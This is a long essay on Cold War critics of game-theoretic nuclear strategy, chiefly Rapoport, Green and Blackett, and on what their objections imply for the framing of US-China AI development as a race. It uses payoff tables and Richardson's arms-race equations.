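# Cold War critics of nuclear strategy and what their objections say about the US-China AI race

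## The strategists, their critics and the idea of an AI race

In the 1950s and early 1960s, a small group of American civilians worked out a theory of how to own nuclear weapons without having to use them. Many of them worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied military strategy using scientific methods. The best known were the economist Thomas Schelling, the physicist Herman Kahn and the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter. They drew on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

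Other scientists objected at the time, including the mathematician Anatol Rapoport and the founders of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They complained that the strategists treated a shared danger as a contest, based their models on numbers nobody knew, and gave too little thought to talking with the other side. The US government now describes AI development as a race that America must win. Whether the same complaints apply to that description depends largely on which game, if any, the United States and China are playing.

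### The problem of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh the act's gains. The idea was fairly simple while only one side could destroy the other. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons, an American president who carried out the threat would bring ruin on his own country, and Soviet leaders had reason to doubt he would. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) set out what a dozen years of thinking about this had taught. A threat has to be credible, and its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would hurt the side that made it. It also needs an implied promise to leave the enemy alone if he complies. A country that is too good at surprise attack may even provoke one, because its opponent may prefer striking first to being disarmed.

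Many well-informed people thought that two nuclear forces would cancel each other out. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) replied that deterrence "is not automatic", because only weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike can deter one. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten American hydrogen bombs would restrain an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated a chance of about one in a million that any one of ten dispersed and sheltered bombers would survive such an attack. A surviving bomber would still have to receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy its target.

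Wohlstetter, a leading strategist, had partly made the critics' complaint about numbers himself. He called the whole subject "wildly uncertain", although that estimate sounds exact, and reported that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

Game theory was then a young field, founded by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with a book in 1944. Schelling saw that it suited the study of deterrence, since a threat deters only through what the other side expects. He also saw that soldiers had almost no university research to draw on, unlike people who made economic or medical policy. Herman Kahn spent more than a decade at RAND studying how weapons and strategy affect each other. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, a hostile history, describes expertise passing from experienced commanders to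 "blackboard consultants". Amadae calls their approach strategic rationality, which treats policy as each side's best choice given the other's likely choices, calculated from stated payoffs.

Schelling wrote that the promise of game theory in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled". He assumed rational behaviour because it helped to build theory, and he warned that the resulting theory could be a caricature.

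### Five games

A player is anyone whose choice affects the result, here government A or government B. A strategy is a plan of action, which in the simplest games is a single choice, such as holding back from building a new weapon or building it. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. A player's best reply is the strategy that gives the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. In a Nash equilibrium, both players are making best replies, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

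In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses.

| Zero-sum game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| A builds | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Building gets A 2 instead of 0 if B holds back, and 0 instead of −2 if B builds. So A builds, and B does too, for the same reasons. Each gets 0, the same as if both had held back. No other outcome is better for both, so they have no joint gain to make from an agreement.

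Schelling thought pure conflict, in which the players' interests are completely opposed, was very rare in reality and limited to something like a war of extermination. He saw most conflicts as mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. This was less obvious than he had supposed. John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing a book on disarmament, told him that he had not understood that mixed-motive conflicts could exist until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*.

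In the other four tables, the numbers are only ranks, from 4 for a player's best outcome to 1 for the worst. The rankings for Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and stag hunt follow Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985).

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Here A does better by building, whether B holds back (4 against 3) or builds (2 against 1), and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 2, when both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Neither has to be malicious or misread the other, and in a single round A would build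 even if it firmly believed B would hold back.

| Chicken | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Applied to the race, A does best to build if B will hold back, and to hold back if B will build. A cautious player who looks only at the worst result of each choice will hold back, because the worst payoff from holding back is 2 and the worst from building is 1. A bolder player tries to commit first. Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, recounts how Rapoport taught a tactic he credited to Kahn, which was to tear off the steering wheel and throw it away where the other driver can see. But the other driver may do the same, and then neither can swerve.

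| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, hunters who stay at their posts will catch a stag, but one who runs after a rabbit lets the stag escape. If a race has this structure, both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and A's best reply is to do whatever B does, so A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. Suppose A's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 3 if only B does, 2 if neither does and 1 if only A does. A should then hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is better than one in two. If holding back alone were a catastrophe, worth −3 instead of 1, A would need to be more than five-sixths sure of B, even though it values mutual restraint as much as before.

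| Deadlock | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, both sides would rather compete than both hold back. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side builds regardless of what the other does, but here mutual restraint would not have left both better off. Oye's example is an American and a Soviet government that both prefer an arms race to arms control. If even one government has that preference, an agreement can't benefit both.

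Oye advises anyone who observes a conflict to consider deadlock before asking why the two sides missed a chance to cooperate. The advice came from Wagner, who argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. This advice is awkward for critics of any arms race, who generally assume that both sides would be better off without one.

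Governments that want only safety can still end up competing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma as a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy inevitably threatened every country with a coast, trade or colonies. According to Jervis, the fear of being the only one to hold back drives the dilemma, so states that could survive being cheated can wait and see. He read the American quarrel over the hydrogen bomb this way. The two sides disagreed about one cell in the tables, the outcome if the United States held back and the Soviet Union did not. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, while supporters expected catastrophe if it did.

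### The critics, 1955 to 1964

Scientists had begun to object before the strategists published their best-known work. In July 1955 *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, signed by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, urged people to stop asking what steps could give their own side a military victory, "for there no longer are such steps". The signatories wrote that the danger was common to all and that people who understood it might avert it together. Reasoning about incentives much as a RAND analyst might have, they expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs as soon as a war broke out, despite any peacetime promises, because a side that made them alone would win.

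The manifesto also called for a conference of scientists, and the first one met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. According to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, twenty-two scientists attended. Scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, signed the closing statement. They observed that when the strategic balance is delicate, even secondary questions take on strategic importance, so any proposed solution looks like a gain for one side (Pugwash 1957). They expected confidence to grow from small agreements in limited fields, not to appear suddenly. In later years the conferences kept scientists from the two blocs in contact.

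Game theorists then began to criticize how strategists were using their subject. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, Zagare (2018), who defends game theory, counts Morgenstern among the critics by 1961 and Rapoport by 1964, the year of Rapoport's book *Strategy and Conscience*. Rapoport had a doctorate in mathematics from Chicago, and Schelling had called his 1957 essay on the mathematical theory of war "magnificent". Rapoport's main objection was that a notion of rationality that makes sense in zero-sum games misleads people in other games.

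### The race framing and three objections

The race framing describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one of them must win. Its plainest official statement is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, issued in July 2025, which opens by saying that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, the plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits.

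Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, identified China as the rival. The plan itself compares the contest to the space race, in which the runner-up lost little besides prestige. The race wording was still in use in September 2026, when AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) referred to a "race for AI supremacy". That month, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, asked whether the leading technological powers could learn to compete and cooperate at once.

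The complaint about zero-sum framing is that people who talk of winning overlook outcomes in which both sides lose. For AI, these might include an accident or misuse that neither country could contain. This complaint clearly fails against Schelling, who built his theory on common interests, but it may fit politicians better. The complaint about modelling assumptions is that strategists used payoffs and probabilities nobody has measured and treated a whole state as one calculating player. The complaint about neglected communication is that they studied threats closely but undervalued what adversaries can learn by meeting. A person could accept any one of these complaints and reject the others.

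A critic can identify a gap in someone's reasoning without any data. Jervis found an example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared the results if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the possibility that neither would build, although he would have needed evidence about Russia to know whether that outcome was achievable.

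Analysts can use a formal model to work out what follows from a set of payoffs, but they have to get the payoffs from somewhere else. Two analysts who choose different payoffs can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. One bad model does not discredit the method, just as, in Zagare's comparison, a collapsed bridge is no reason to give up engineering.

In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs, so there is no doubt about what they are, and can vary one condition at a time, at random or by design, such as whether the players may talk. In early 1950 two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times. The players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, replied that their behaviour over a hundred rounds did not show that defecting would be irrational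 in a single round. Generalising from two colleagues to two governments is even harder to justify.

The Cold War shows how real governments acted when the stakes were real, but it happened only once. Von Neumann wrongly believed that nuclear war with the Soviet Union was inevitable. The economist Alexander Field concluded that deterrence had worked because humans are not entirely rational. Zagare replied that a consistent game-theoretic account can also explain the peace. The absence of war fits both explanations, but records of what leaders believed at the time can narrow the choice between them.

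Present-day observation is the only direct evidence about the two countries and AI, but it can also mislead. In September 2026, the two presidents agreed to open a line of communication about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Less than two months later, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Such statements show what leaders want others to hear, but only sometimes what they would accept. What the two countries build doesn't show which game they are in either, because both sides build in the zero-sum game, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in deadlock and in a stag hunt without trust. A better test would be an offer of mutual restraint that each side could check and enforce. A government would have reason to accept it in a Prisoner's Dilemma but would reject it in deadlock.

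## Rapoport's case against strategic thinking

All five games assume two governments that know what they want and choose accordingly. Anatol Rapoport thought much of the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union did not work that way. He knew both peoples, having come from Russia to Chicago as a boy, as Kopelman recounts in *Tit for Tat and Beyond*. He trained as a concert pianist in Vienna and took up mathematics in his late twenties. During the Second World War he was a liaison officer between the American and Soviet air forces in Alaska, where he gave instructions in Russian from a control tower. In 1955 he moved to the University of Michigan, where he turned to studying war and peace.

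### Fights, games and debates

In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), Rapoport divided conflicts according to what each side wants to do to the other. In a fight, each wants to destroy the opponent or drive him away. Rapoport's *Three Modes of Conflict* (1961) describes this opponent as "just a noxious stimulus", and each side's attacks automatically provoke the other's. In a game, each player wants to outwit an opponent who is bound by the same rules. In a debate, each wants to change the other's mind. These categories can overlap. In *The Game of Politics* (1962), a review of the book, the game theorist Robert Aumann cited a passage in the Bible where young men go out to "play" before their commanders and run swords into each other.

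For the fight, Rapoport used a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who spent some thirty years on a mathematical theory of war. Rapoport (1957), in *Lewis F. Richardson's mathematical theory of war*, thought its assumptions clear enough that a critic could judge the whole theory by examining them. If x and y are the armaments of two countries, the speed at which each arms is:

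dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first country arms faster the more weapons its rival has (ky), more slowly the more its own weapons already cost it (−ax), and faster if it has a standing grievance (g). A negative g stands for goodwill. The second equation has the same form for the other country.

The race levels off if ab is greater than kl. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms. The first will eventually want k/a more units, and the second will respond to each of those with l/b units. The second country's original unit therefore leads it to add kl/ab more. If that fraction is less than one, each round is smaller than the last, and the race levels off with x at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y at (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If the fraction is more than one, each round is larger and both countries' arms grow without limit.

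In this example, two countries start with no arms and have the same grievance, 10 units a year. In the stable case, cost restrains each country twice as strongly as fear drives it (a = b = 2, k = l = 1). In the runaway case, these values are reversed (a = b = 1, k = l = 2).

| Years | Each country's arms, stable case | Each country's arms, runaway case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
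| 3 | 9.5 | 190.9 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

Goodwill doesn't necessarily stop the arms race in the runaway case. If both grievances become goodwill of the same size (g = h = −10), there is a balance at 10 units each, but any departure from it grows. Countries that start at 11 units each will have about 30 after three years, while countries that start at 9 will have disarmed completely.

Richardson thought Europe had been on the wrong side of such a hill before 1914. The defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria came to £199 million in 1909 and rose by £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million in the next four years. If the two alliances had the same coefficients, adding their equations together gives a straight-line relation between total spending and its yearly increase. The four increases lie remarkably close to such a line, rising by about £0.7 million for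 every extra million in the total. Extended backwards, the line reaches zero growth at about £195 million. Richardson concluded that goodwill between the alliances would have offset that much spending, and that they were already just above it. But the fit rests on only four points, all from one race that ended in war, and later attempts to estimate the equations have gone much less well.

No one in this model decides to have an arms race. Richardson said it described what people would do if they did not stop to think. But governments sometimes do, as the economist Michael Intriligator pointed out at RAND in *Some simple models of arms races* (1964). He noted that Richardson's model left out strategy and limits on resources, and he redrew it with curves that show each country's best stock of weapons given the other's. The curves for two calculating governments can have exactly the same shape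 as those for two frightened ones, so a historian can't tell from the budgets alone whether an arms race was a fight or a game.

Rapoport wanted to turn both into debates. He distinguished three ways of changing someone's mind, which he named after Pavlov, Freud and the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Pavlov's way is to reward and punish, which requires more control over the other person than an opponent will normally allow. Freud's is to expose the hidden motives behind a belief, which anti-Communists and Communists had each done to the other without converting anybody. Rogers's way is to make the other person feel less threatened, and Rapoport drew three rules from it:

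1. State the opponent's view so well that the opponent is satisfied with the statement, and ask the same in return.
2. Look for the conditions under which that view is right, which Rapoport called its region of validity.
3. Assume that the opponent is similar to oneself, look for his faults in oneself and credit him with one's own virtues.

Rapoport tried to follow the rules himself. *Fights, Games, and Debates* ends with a case for collectivism and a case for individualism, of roughly equal length.

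Marshall Wood of the National Planning Association, an American research body, made the best reply. Wood (1961), in *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper*, accepted the rules for disputes between individuals but pointed out that a national leader also has to answer to people at home, some of whom will criticize every concession. He also thought Rapoport had assumed that both sides wanted to end the conflict and had similar minds, and he didn't believe either was true of the United States and the Soviet Union. He added that Rapoport's comments on Wood's own paper, in the same issue, showed how hard the rules were to keep.

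The remark about constituencies is more damaging, because it would hold even if both leaders were sincere. Rapoport later accepted part of this criticism. In 1968, during the Vietnam War, he wrote that a method, like a proposition, is valid only within limits, and that his own did not apply to a government at war.

### The argument in five steps

Rapoport said later that in his first years at Michigan he had tried to criticize the strategists on their own ground. After the American air strikes on North Vietnam, he no longer thought he could keep moral questions out, Kopelman reports. The case he built against them between 1960 and 1965 contains both kinds of criticism, and it has five steps:

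1. War and peace between nuclear powers are not a zero-sum game, so a theory of how to win does not fit them.
2. Game theory requires a payoff for every outcome, and nobody can measure the payoff of mass death.
3. It often requires probabilities as well, and for an event that happens once, or has never happened, there are no known frequencies to supply them.
4. In a mixed-motive game "rational" has no single meaning, because each player's reasoning for itself leads to a different choice from their reasoning as a pair.
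5. A strategist has to shut out conscience in order to work, and his method looks neutral only because its moral assumptions are hidden.

Someone who rejects the first step can still accept the rest, and Rapoport's best-known opponent was in roughly that position.

### Whom the zero-sum charge hits

In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Rapoport argued at length that the strategists were wrong to treat the international situation as a zero-sum game. According to a 1970 review in The New York Review of Books, he considered this a worse error than simplifying the situation. To analyse a zero-sum game mathematically, the strategists also had to assume that each player always finds the best move and that neither cares at all what happens to the other.

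Schelling reviewed the book the year it came out. He had already answered this charge in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which is about adversaries who have something in common. He compared limited war to manoeuvring in a traffic jam. He also compared deterring the Russians to deterring one's own children, and parents who threaten a child do not want to defeat it.

The zero-sum charge fits some other people better. Von Neumann's theory gives two opponents definite advice when their game is zero-sum, but analysts who hoped to apply that advice to nuclear war found that both sides could lose disastrously. The rest of the theory helped them much less. *Game Theory & the Nuclear Standoff* blames von Neumann for calling the subject a theory of games, because the word "games" encouraged people to think of strategy as something to win, like chess or poker. Politicians could make this mistake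 without any theory, as John Strachey did before he read Schelling.

Rapoport himself also made the charge against Communists. In *New Logic for the Test Ban*, an article in The Nation (1961), he wrote that the habit of asking only who will prevail over whom was at its crudest in Communist philosophy. He made a different complaint about the strategists, which does apply to Schelling. He wrote that even an impartial strategist, who considers the interests of both sides, considers them "one side at a time".

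### Payoffs and probabilities

Nobody can measure the payoffs, but that matters only in some games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, ranking the outcomes is enough. A player who prefers 4 to 3 and 2 to 1 will build, and replacing those numbers with any others in the same order doesn't change that choice. But when a player's best choice depends on how likely the other is to do something, the sizes of the gaps between payoffs matter too. In the stag hunt, making a single outcome worse raised the trust that A needed from one-half to five-sixths.

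Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for finding such sizes gives a player's best outcome 100 and the worst 0. An outcome in between is worth 90 if the player would just as soon have it for certain as take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best and a 10 per cent chance of the worst. Suppose that for an American government the best outcome is a Soviet retreat, the worst is nuclear war and the one in between is a continued stand-off. An analyst who writes 90 for the stand-off is assuming that the government would accept one chance in ten of nuclear war in exchange for nine chances in ten of a Soviet retreat. The number measures an appetite for risk, and it is hard to say whose appetite should count, since most of the people who would die have no part in the decision. The 1970 reviewer in The New York Review of Books warned that a reader who sees a precise figure easily forgets how rough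 the estimate behind it was.

A strategist can reply that governments compare these outcomes anyway. Kahn did so openly in *On Escalation* (1965), which starts from the premise that a very bad peace might have worse consequences than many wars, even some nuclear ones. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called the premise "unexceptionable in the abstract, though deceptive in the specific", which seems fair. A president who decides whether to risk war over a city has ranked war against losing the city, even if he never writes the ranking down. But an analyst can infer at most a ranking from his choice, and many of the strategists' calculations needed more.

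Probabilities are similarly hard to establish. Suppose a threat gains 10 units if it works and loses 1,000 if it leads to war. It is worth making only if the chance of war is below about 1 per cent. An insurer would look for records of similar cases, and would need about 300 crises that had all ended peacefully to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was so low. The Cold War had only a handful of crises, and no two were much alike. An analyst who puts the risk at half a per cent will advise making the threat, one who puts it at 2 per cent will advise against it, and no existing record can show which of them is right.

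The usual answer is that a probability can be a degree of belief rather than a frequency. A person who has to act under uncertainty acts on beliefs of some kind, so he may as well make them explicit and consistent. This answer is sound, and it justifies part of the strategists' work. Wohlstetter's estimate of how many bombers would survive an attack depended largely on things that engineers could test, such as the accuracy of missiles and the strength of shelters. But no such test could show whether Khrushchev would back down. A strategist who put a probability on it was reporting his own opinion, and any expected payoff he calculated from that probability still depended on that opinion.

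### Two meanings of "rational"

Even with perfect numbers, Rapoport thought, the strategists would go wrong. In The Nation he imagined two states, X and Y, that have both announced an end to nuclear tests. Each can secretly resume them, and he assumed that the other would not find out. He gave the outcomes these payoffs, with X's first:

| Test ban | Y holds back | Y tests |
|---|---|---|
| X holds back | 5, 5 | −10, 10 |
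| X tests | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. X and Y each score 5 more by testing, whatever the other does, so both test and get −5 when they could have had 5. In a later account of the original story, Rapoport called the two prisoners "individually rational" but "collectively not rational".

Rapoport complained that game theorists had avoided the problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that players who would gain by joining forces could always do so, but two states that each decide in secret cannot. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote the standard textbook, joked that there ought to be a law against such games and that there frequently is. Others concluded that both sides should test and that it was unrealistic to expect anything better. Rapoport found this last view the least satisfactory, though he thought it at least showed the source of the problem.

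Rapoport drew his own solution from the history of mathematics and physics. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a square in terms of its side, and mathematicians resolved the puzzle only when they enlarged their idea of number. To understand relativity, a student has to stop asking for the "real" time between two events. Rapoport similarly wanted governments to stop asking what happens if the other side chooses differently. He proposed a kind of rationality close to Kant's account of moral choice, in which one chooses whatever would be to one's advantage if everyone else chose it too. If both states hold back, each gets 5, and if both test, each gets −5, so by this rule each should hold back.

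The analogy is weak here. Physicists dropped the question about real time because it had no answer in the new theory. But the question of what happens to a state that holds back when its opponent doesn't still has an answer in Rapoport's own table, a payoff of −10. He admitted that a state which holds back is tacitly assuming that its opponent will do the same, and that strategic thinkers have no grounds for this assumption. Under his payoffs, X does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that Y will make the same choice as X, whichever that is, is greater than two in three. Two governments that reason alike might be that similar. But X's secret decision can't cause Y's, and X would have to stake its safety on the resemblance.

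A strategist would rather change the game than redefine "rational". Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a secret test, and if they do, the agreement collapses and both sides test. With Rapoport's payoffs, cheating on a state that keeps its word is then worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails, while honesty is worth 5. Honesty is the better choice once the chance of detection is better than one in three, so even modest inspection can be enough, and neither state has to reason like a Kantian. Playing the game many times also changes it. Rapoport studied repeated play in his laboratory, and this work led to his strategy of tit for tat.

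This reply answers Rapoport's prescription better than his diagnosis. He had specified that nobody would detect the tests, and in that case the strategists could offer only mutual loss. The fear that the other side would break faith also had a real basis. Five months after the article appeared, the Soviet Union ended the actual moratorium by resuming its tests, although it did so openly.

### Strategy and conscience

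Rapoport's moral criticism began with how specialists handle dilemmas. He wrote in The Nation that an expert takes responsibility for one kind of problem on condition that he need not answer for any other, and is uncomfortable when someone questions the goals. When critics object that deterrence means holding whole populations hostage, the strategists reply that they did not create the climate that makes this permissible. Rapoport thought they had helped create it by describing every problem as a strategic one, which made it harder for governments to see any other kind. He advised people to stop listening to the strategists and attend to feeding the hungry and healing the sick. Wohlstetter could have answered that a government that took this advice would still have Soviet missiles pointed at it, and would still face the strategic problem of keeping its bombers safe.

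Rapoport went further in *Strategy and Conscience*, arguing that the strategists were reviving the formal art of war of the eighteenth century and with it the idea that war is a normal event among civilized nations. He exempted most game theorists, who in his experience made no grand claims for their subject. Philip Green's *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* likewise attacked the strategists for borrowing the authority of an academic discipline. Rapoport granted that strategists might have ordinary decent feelings in private life but argued that they could not use them at work. "One cannot play chess if one becomes aware of the pieces as living souls," he wrote, in a passage Kopelman quotes.

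The hidden assumption is easiest to see when an analyst fills in a payoff table. In the test ban game, X's payoff is whatever X's government cares about, so the analyst has to decide whether to treat harm to Y's citizens as a loss, a gain or irrelevant. Game theory doesn't determine which is right. An analyst who leaves the harm out has made a moral choice that is no longer visible in the finished table.

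A defender of game theory will say that concern for the opponent can be added to the payoffs. The 1970 reviewer doubted this. People often regret the harm they do to an opponent, he wrote, and as far as he could see, game theory could not represent such a conflict within one competitor. It can do so in part: if each state in the test ban game adds more than one-third of the other's payoff to its own, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other state does, and the dilemma disappears without any trust, inspection or new idea of rationality. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, unselfish players can still face a Prisoner's Dilemma if their goals differ. Two governments that sincerely want the best for humanity but disagree about what that is could race as hard as two selfish ones.

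Rapoport would not have accepted the fraction as a substitute for conscience. He believed that strategy and conscience were inherently incompatible, so no one could keep both in view. To him, a strategist who gave other people's deaths less than full weight was still treating people as pieces in a game. This disagreement is about what moral thinking is, so no payoff table can resolve it. But the strategists also had a moral case. If a careful study of shelters, warning systems or safe bombers makes war less likely, a person with a conscience has a reason to do that study and the arithmetic it requires.

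The two sides did argue in public. In 1965 Donald Brennan, who worked with Kahn at the Hudson Institute, reviewed *Strategy and Conscience* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Rapoport replied in the same issue with *The Sources of Anguish*. Rapoport's *Chicken a la Kahn*, published in the Virginia Quarterly Review the same year, reviewed Kahn's *On Escalation*. The title refers to Kahn's comparison of escalation, which he called a "competition in risk-taking", to the game of Chicken. The game illustrates Rapoport's complaint about reasoning for one side at a time, since throwing away the steering wheel is good advice only if just one driver gets it. Kahn's defenders could say that he described such tactics so that governments would recognize the danger. The American military evidently saw some use in hearing from both men, since the National War College reprinted Rapoport's essay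 for its courses in September 1965.

The reviewer in The New York Review of Books found a different weakness in *Strategy and Conscience*. He admired the book's long discussion of relations between the United States and Russia and its plea for toleration between the two ideologies, but he noticed that the chapters on game theory contributed nothing to this advice. Rapoport's political views came from knowing both cultures, and he had not needed the theory to reach them and could not use it to check them.

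Rapoport had never claimed otherwise. According to the summary of his *Scientific American* article "The Use and Misuse of Game Theory" (1962), game theory could not solve the problems of human conflict, but it could teach people what they would have to do to solve them rationally. He compared it to psychology, which gives people insight into themselves without telling them how to manage anyone else. In *Game Theory Defined* (1992), he still insisted that a theory of what rational players should do can't predict what people will do. The reviewer was right about the advice, but Rapoport did need game theory for his criticism of the strategists. He needed the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that two governments in an arms race could both reason correctly and still end up where neither wanted to be.

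## Other critics of calculated deterrence and the strategists' defence

Rapoport wanted governments to adopt a new idea of rationality. Other critics kept the old idea but questioned whether the strategists' assumptions were true. They included a political scientist, two British scientists who had used calculation to help fight the Second World War, and a founder of game theory.

### Philip Green and the authority of science

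The political scientist Philip Green made the broadest attack in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, which the magazine Dissent published in January 1964. He thought the strategists had chosen their policies first and produced the analysis afterwards, as a way of "logically describing—but not of validating" what they already supported. He developed the argument in his 1966 book *Deadly Logic*. He believed the scientific form mattered because the public trusts an expert's calculation more than an ordinary opinion. If only supporters of deterrence could count as experts, its opponents would find it harder to get a hearing.

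Green's best example was Herman Kahn's work on civil defence, which drew on a 1958 RAND report. Nobody had seen civil defence at work in a nuclear war, so the report's figures for deaths, genetic damage and economic recovery rested on assumptions. Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a likely attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. He could answer that attacks differ in size, and that an honest analyst shows how much this affects the result. But he also admitted that his team had not studied how the effects of an attack would interact. They were confident that the country could handle radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties "if they occurred by themselves", but had doubts about all three together.

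Green's criticism succeeds here, because a real attack would cause all these problems at once. Suppose a country has a 90 per cent chance of coping with each of three such problems. Its chance of coping with all three is only 73 per cent, even if none of them makes the others worse. Fallout that keeps repair crews indoors would make the destruction worse, so the true figure would be lower, and Kahn had no data to estimate how much lower.

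Green also criticized one of Schelling's experiments. Schelling told two people, separately, to divide $100 into two piles, one for each of them. If their divisions matched, they got the money; otherwise they got nothing. Most people chose an even split. Schelling inferred that opponents can agree without talking when one solution stands out, and suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might likewise recognize the line between using and not using nuclear weapons. Green pointed out that Schelling's players had little or nothing at stake, shared a culture and had no quarrel with each other. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had run similar experiments that induced something closer to real hostility, and his tentative conclusions were the opposite of Schelling's.

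Green was right that the experiment could not support a conclusion about two hostile governments. The fact that neither government used a nuclear weapon during the Cold War does not vindicate the experiment, because fear of retaliation would also explain it. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, adds that a player who has matched the other's division has no reason to change it, while governments in a crisis may be strongly tempted to use a nuclear weapon.

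Green's general charge is harder to defend. A strategist's earlier commitment to deterrence is a good reason to check his assumptions, but it can't show that his conclusion is false.

### Governments as single players

Deterrence theorists usually wrote as if each country were one person with one set of goals. Green described the American government as a battlefield where officials fought over what the national interest required. These officials also often received wrong information. Green's example was the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States led by about ten to one, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only four operational intercontinental missiles.

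The history of one targeting strategy supports Green. Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's forces instead of its cities, and analysts at RAND had promoted it as a way to keep a nuclear war limited. In June 1958 the head of the Air Force, Thomas White, said he was "disturbed" by such talk of restraint, but two years later he supported the strategy. Field finds no sign that RAND's writing changed his mind. The Navy was about to deploy submarine missiles that were almost invulnerable but only accurate enough to hit cities. Counterforce gave the Air Force a task that the Navy could not perform, but an analyst who treated the United States as a single player would have looked for the explanation in Soviet actions.

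Even after the government adopted a more flexible war plan, the Air Force refused to reprogram its missiles to allow it. The Air Force gave in only after losing its funding for a month.

So treating a government as a single player poorly describes how it chooses. This does less harm when the question is physical, such as whether bombers on an airfield would survive a raid, because the answer does not depend on which faction in Moscow ordered it.

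### The operational researchers

P. M. S. Blackett and Solly Zuckerman were both comfortable with numbers. They had worked in operational research, in which scientists studied military operations to improve them. According to American Heritage, its questions included how much explosive a bomb needed to damage a given target, and whether an aeroplane should carry heavy armour or fly faster without it. Blackett, a physicist who later won the Nobel Prize, helped to devise the convoy system that protected Allied shipping from German submarines.

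According to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League, Blackett and his British colleagues worked from the numbers in operational records, while an American team under Philip Morse spent a week deriving a mathematical theory of submarine search before it studied the records. Morse could then compare his theory with a room full of reports on attacks against submarines, but no such records existed for nuclear war.

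Blackett attacked the strategists in the magazine Encounter in April 1961. According to The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961), he denied that thermonuclear weapons gave an aggressor an enormous advantage. He argued that retaliation was now so likely to be effective that no rational statesman would plan an aggressive war, and that the main risk came from people who were frightened, humiliated or mad. If he was right, the strategists had focused on the wrong danger, since a theory that assumes calculating opponents gives little help with such people.

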